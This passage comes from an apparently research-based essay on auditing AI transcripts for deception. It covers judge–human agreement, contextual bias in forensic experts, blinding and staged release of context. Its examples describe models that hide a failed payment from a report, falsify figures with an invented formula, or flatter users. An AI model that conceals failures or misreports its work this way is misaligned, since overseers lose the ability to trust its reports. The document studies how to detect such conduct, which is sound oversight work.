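The two people agreed with each other more than either agreed with the AI judge, which flagged more responses than they did. The study's rates for these three behaviours are therefore probably too high by human standards. Its comparison of interfaces could still be right if the judge overcounts equally in both. But if the judge is more likely to wrongly flag responses in a warmer style, it may have exaggerated the difference, and the paper doesn't report human agreement separately for each interface. The result for siding with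 both people avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the judge.

Other checks have found higher agreement. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), a study of how instructions to pursue profit affect models' conduct, had two people code 100 cases. The study's most important distinction was whether a response was permissive. The two coders' kappa on this was 0.68, and the panel of AI judges had kappas of 0.71 and 0.81 with them. For *SciIntBench* (2026), three people independently judged whether 1,000 responses complied with norms of research integrity. Their kappas ranged from 0.85 to 0.89, and agreement was lowest when the prompts were covert. It is probably easier to judge whether one response breaks a rule than to infer a motive from a long transcript.

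A high overall agreement rate can hide lower agreement on the hardest verdicts. For *ATOD* (2026), one of the researchers checked 2,880 decisions by an AI judge about conversations in which a system carries out tasks. The researcher agreed with 94.0% of all the decisions, but with only 81.6% of those about whether the system's unprompted help was beneficial. There were only 190 decisions of this kind, so they had little effect on the overall rate.

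### How context changes experts' verdicts

Much of the experimental evidence on how background information affects expert verdicts comes from forensic science. After the Madrid train bombings, the FBI matched a fingerprint from the investigation to an innocent man, and several other experts confirmed the match. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, used this mistake to test five fingerprint examiners with an average of 17 years' experience.

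1. The researchers found a pair of prints that each examiner had declared a match in a real case about five years earlier. Two other experts, who knew nothing about the study, confirmed that all five pairs matched.
2. A colleague gave each examiner their old pair but said it was the FBI's mistaken match.
3. The examiners received instructions to ignore this background and judge only the prints. They had agreed to a secret test at some point in the next year, but didn't know this was it.

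Three examiners now said the prints didn't match, one said there was too little information to decide, and only one still declared a match.

With five examiners, the true rate of changed verdicts could plausibly be anywhere from about 38% to 96%. The study also had no comparison group that re-examined old prints without a story, so ordinary inconsistency may account for some of the changes. Inconsistency is unlikely to explain all of them, since three examiners went from a definite match to a definite non-match.

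*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) describes another experiment, in which examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements after Dror and Charlton led them to believe that a suspect had confessed or had an alibi. Extra information tends to influence judgements more when the evidence is difficult or ambiguous, as a transcript that may or may not show deception often is.

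Stewart and Kukucka asked 149 members of the public to compare a robber's face with three similar faces, supposedly found by facial recognition software. All three people were presumably innocent. In one task, the researchers randomly gave the faces confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants thought the face with the highest score looked most like the robber, but they accused all three about equally often. In the other task, the researchers randomly assigned a short biography to each face. Of the 84 participants who accused someone, 51% chose the man who had supposedly committed similar crimes, 26% the man who had supposedly been in prison at the time, and 23% the man who had supposedly served in the military. The two tasks used faces of different races, so the experiment can't show that biographies influence people more than scores do.

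Other studies have found similar results. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review by Cooper and Meterko of 29 studies, in 14 forensic disciplines, that demonstrated confirmation bias.

### Blinding and independent second reviews

An auditor who knows that a model's developer has a poor safety record may read an ambiguous sentence as a lie. Blinding the auditor to the names of the model and its developer could prevent this, and the experiments with authorship labels give some reason to think it would help. But a long transcript may reveal which model wrote it. To test the blinding, someone can ask auditors to guess the model after they record their verdicts. The blinding has failed if they usually guess correctly.

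Blinding matters for second reviews too. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), doctoral students reviewed an AI judge's verdicts on 30 transcripts and agreed with 95% of them (kappa = 0.81). Because they were reviewing existing verdicts, some may have accepted a plausible one that they wouldn't have reached themselves, much as people in Beck and colleagues' study accepted wrong suggestions from an AI. The 95% agreement is therefore better evidence that the verdicts looked reasonable than that they were right.

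In *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage*, Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009) gave 43 fingerprint specialists the same six comparisons. Sixteen also saw conclusions supposedly written by an internationally recognised expert, 12 saw conclusions supposedly written by a competent examiner, and 15 saw no conclusions. The researchers tested 86 medical students under the same conditions.

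The earlier conclusions influenced both specialists and students, but influenced the students more. The specialists became more reluctant to declare a match, so they weren't simply copying what they had read. The specialists who saw the conclusions made 4 errors, compared with 46 by the students, although there were more students. Expertise therefore gives a second reviewer some protection, but it is safer to hide the first verdict until the second reviewer has recorded their own.

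### Releasing context in stages

An auditor needs some context. To decide whether the model concealed a failed payment, she needs to know whether its instructions told it to leave failed payments out. Similarly, *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* explains that investigators often need background information to classify an unexplained death, though it can also mislead them.

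Forensic scientists have proposed a way round this called sequential unmasking, in which examiners record what they see in the evidence before they learn more about the case. It began with a 2008 letter about interpreting DNA, reproduced on the web page *Sequential Unmasking*. Dror and Kukucka (2021), in *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)*, extended it to expert decisions in general. As *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains, examiners start with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. An audit of the bookkeeping model might go like this:

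| Stage | What the auditor sees | What she records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The bank records and the model's final report | What the report omits or gets wrong |
| 2 | The transcript and the model's instructions | Whether the model had read about the failed payment, and whether anyone told it to omit it |
| 3 | The model's written reasoning | The most likely explanation and her confidence in it |
| 4 | The model's name, earlier audits and any AI judge's verdict | Any change to her verdict, and why |

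The forensic experiments show that the order of information matters. Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim, in *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability*, found that examiners were more likely to call a fingerprint good enough to use when they saw it beside a non-matching print than when they saw it alone. This is evidence that context can bias judgement, but only indirect evidence that delaying information helps. Stewart and Kukucka accept that the delay won't necessarily prevent bias. But if an auditor's verdict changes sharply at stage 4, a reader of her notes can see what changed it.

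Researchers can also measure how much one piece of context affects scoring. *The Profit Alignment Problem* rescored all 3,600 trials with the models' reasoning hidden. The estimated effect of the profit instructions fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 percentage points, so the result didn't depend on reading the reasoning.

In William Thompson's mathematical model of forensic decisions, the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise markedly if irrelevant information lowers an examiner's threshold for declaring a match. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* uses this model to answer what it describes as a persistent argument that background information makes verdicts more accurate.

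Even informative context distorts a judgement if people count it twice. Suppose the odds that a model is deceptive are 1 to 10 before an audit. The transcript multiplies the odds by 3, and the developer's poor record, as separate evidence, multiplies them by 4. Together they make the odds 12 to 10, a probability of 55%. But if the auditor's verdict already reflects the record and a release committee then counts it again, the odds become 48 to 10, or 83%. The committee can avoid this if the auditor keeps a separate verdict based on the transcript alone.

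### Written criteria and innocent explanations

An auditor who defines concealment after reading the transcripts may choose a definition that fits the cases she already finds suspicious. She could instead write down beforehand that the model conceals a payment failure if it has read that the payment failed, later reports that all payments cleared, and was not told to say so.

The evidence that written criteria improve verdicts is indirect. The annotators for *SciIntBench* used a fixed rubric and agreed closely, but Klem and Peters also used fixed rubrics and published their analysis plan in advance, and their annotators agreed much less. Neither study compared audits with and without written criteria. A written standard also isn't enough by itself. In the GPT-4o case, the Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI had no release test for it.

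Once a transcript meets the criteria, the auditor should look for an innocent explanation. In one round of *LH-Deception*, for example, the AI judge classed a small arithmetic error as an honest mistake. In another, a model inflated an important number tenfold and cited a false formula to justify it, and the judge called this falsification. The human expert agreed with both verdicts, and with 15 of the 16 overall. In the remaining round, the model had cited a source for a measure and then suggested a threshold that the source didn't contain. The judge called this falsification too, but the expert thought the model was only proposing a threshold.

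Agreement in fifteen of sixteen rounds is a good result, but it is compatible with a long-run agreement rate between about 72% and 99%. The range should be wider, because all the rounds came from one interaction.

An auditor can test an innocent explanation by changing the situation and running the model again. Suppose the model's instructions promise it a good review if the accounts are clean, and it omits a failed payment in 15 of 200 runs. If it omits the payment in 14 of 200 runs without the promise, carelessness is a better explanation than deception. If it omits the payment in only one, the promise clearly affects how often it does so. But the promise might have made the model more careless in general, so the auditor should check whether it also leaves out harmless details more often when the promise is there.

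Before running the test, the auditor should write down which result would change her verdict. Otherwise she might treat a difference of 15 omissions to 14 as proof that the model always deceives people. There seems to be little direct evidence on how well this precaution works, but it takes almost no effort. OpenAI's managers could have used it by agreeing, before the A/B test, that favourable clicks wouldn't answer a complaint about flattery.

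### A rule that relies on awareness

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable human overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The Act calls this tendency automation bias.

The requirement doesn't apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, published by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product laws in Annex I.

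Awareness alone is probably a weak safeguard. *Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025) argues that knowing about a bias doesn't stop it, and that deliberately resisting it can make it stronger. Dror calls the belief that willpower is enough the illusion of control. In the 2006 experiment, four of the five examiners changed their verdicts despite an instruction to ignore the background. The researchers didn't teach them about bias, so this isn't a direct test of awareness. In the trials of rater training, which are more direct, students learned to recognise rating errors but didn't rate any more accurately. Overseers may also not notice when they rely on a system too much. Palo Alto University's *Are forensic judgments susceptible to biases derived from social stereotypes?* quotes researchers who concluded that asking examiners whether a stereotype influenced them is an insufficient check.

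Article 14 says that overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for unexpected behaviour, as well as being aware of automation bias. Awareness may also persuade people to accept inconvenient procedures, since an overseer who has never heard of automation bias may see no reason to record a verdict before looking at the system's.

An organisation can test whether people still rely too much on a tool after being warned about it. Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding the faces of people known to be innocent to the results of facial recognition searches, so that errors become visible. An audit team could likewise mix in some transcripts that an AI judge has wrongly labelled deceptive, and show each auditor half of them with the label and half without it. If auditors call 30% of the labelled transcripts deceptive but only 10% of the others, they are relying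 on the judge too much.
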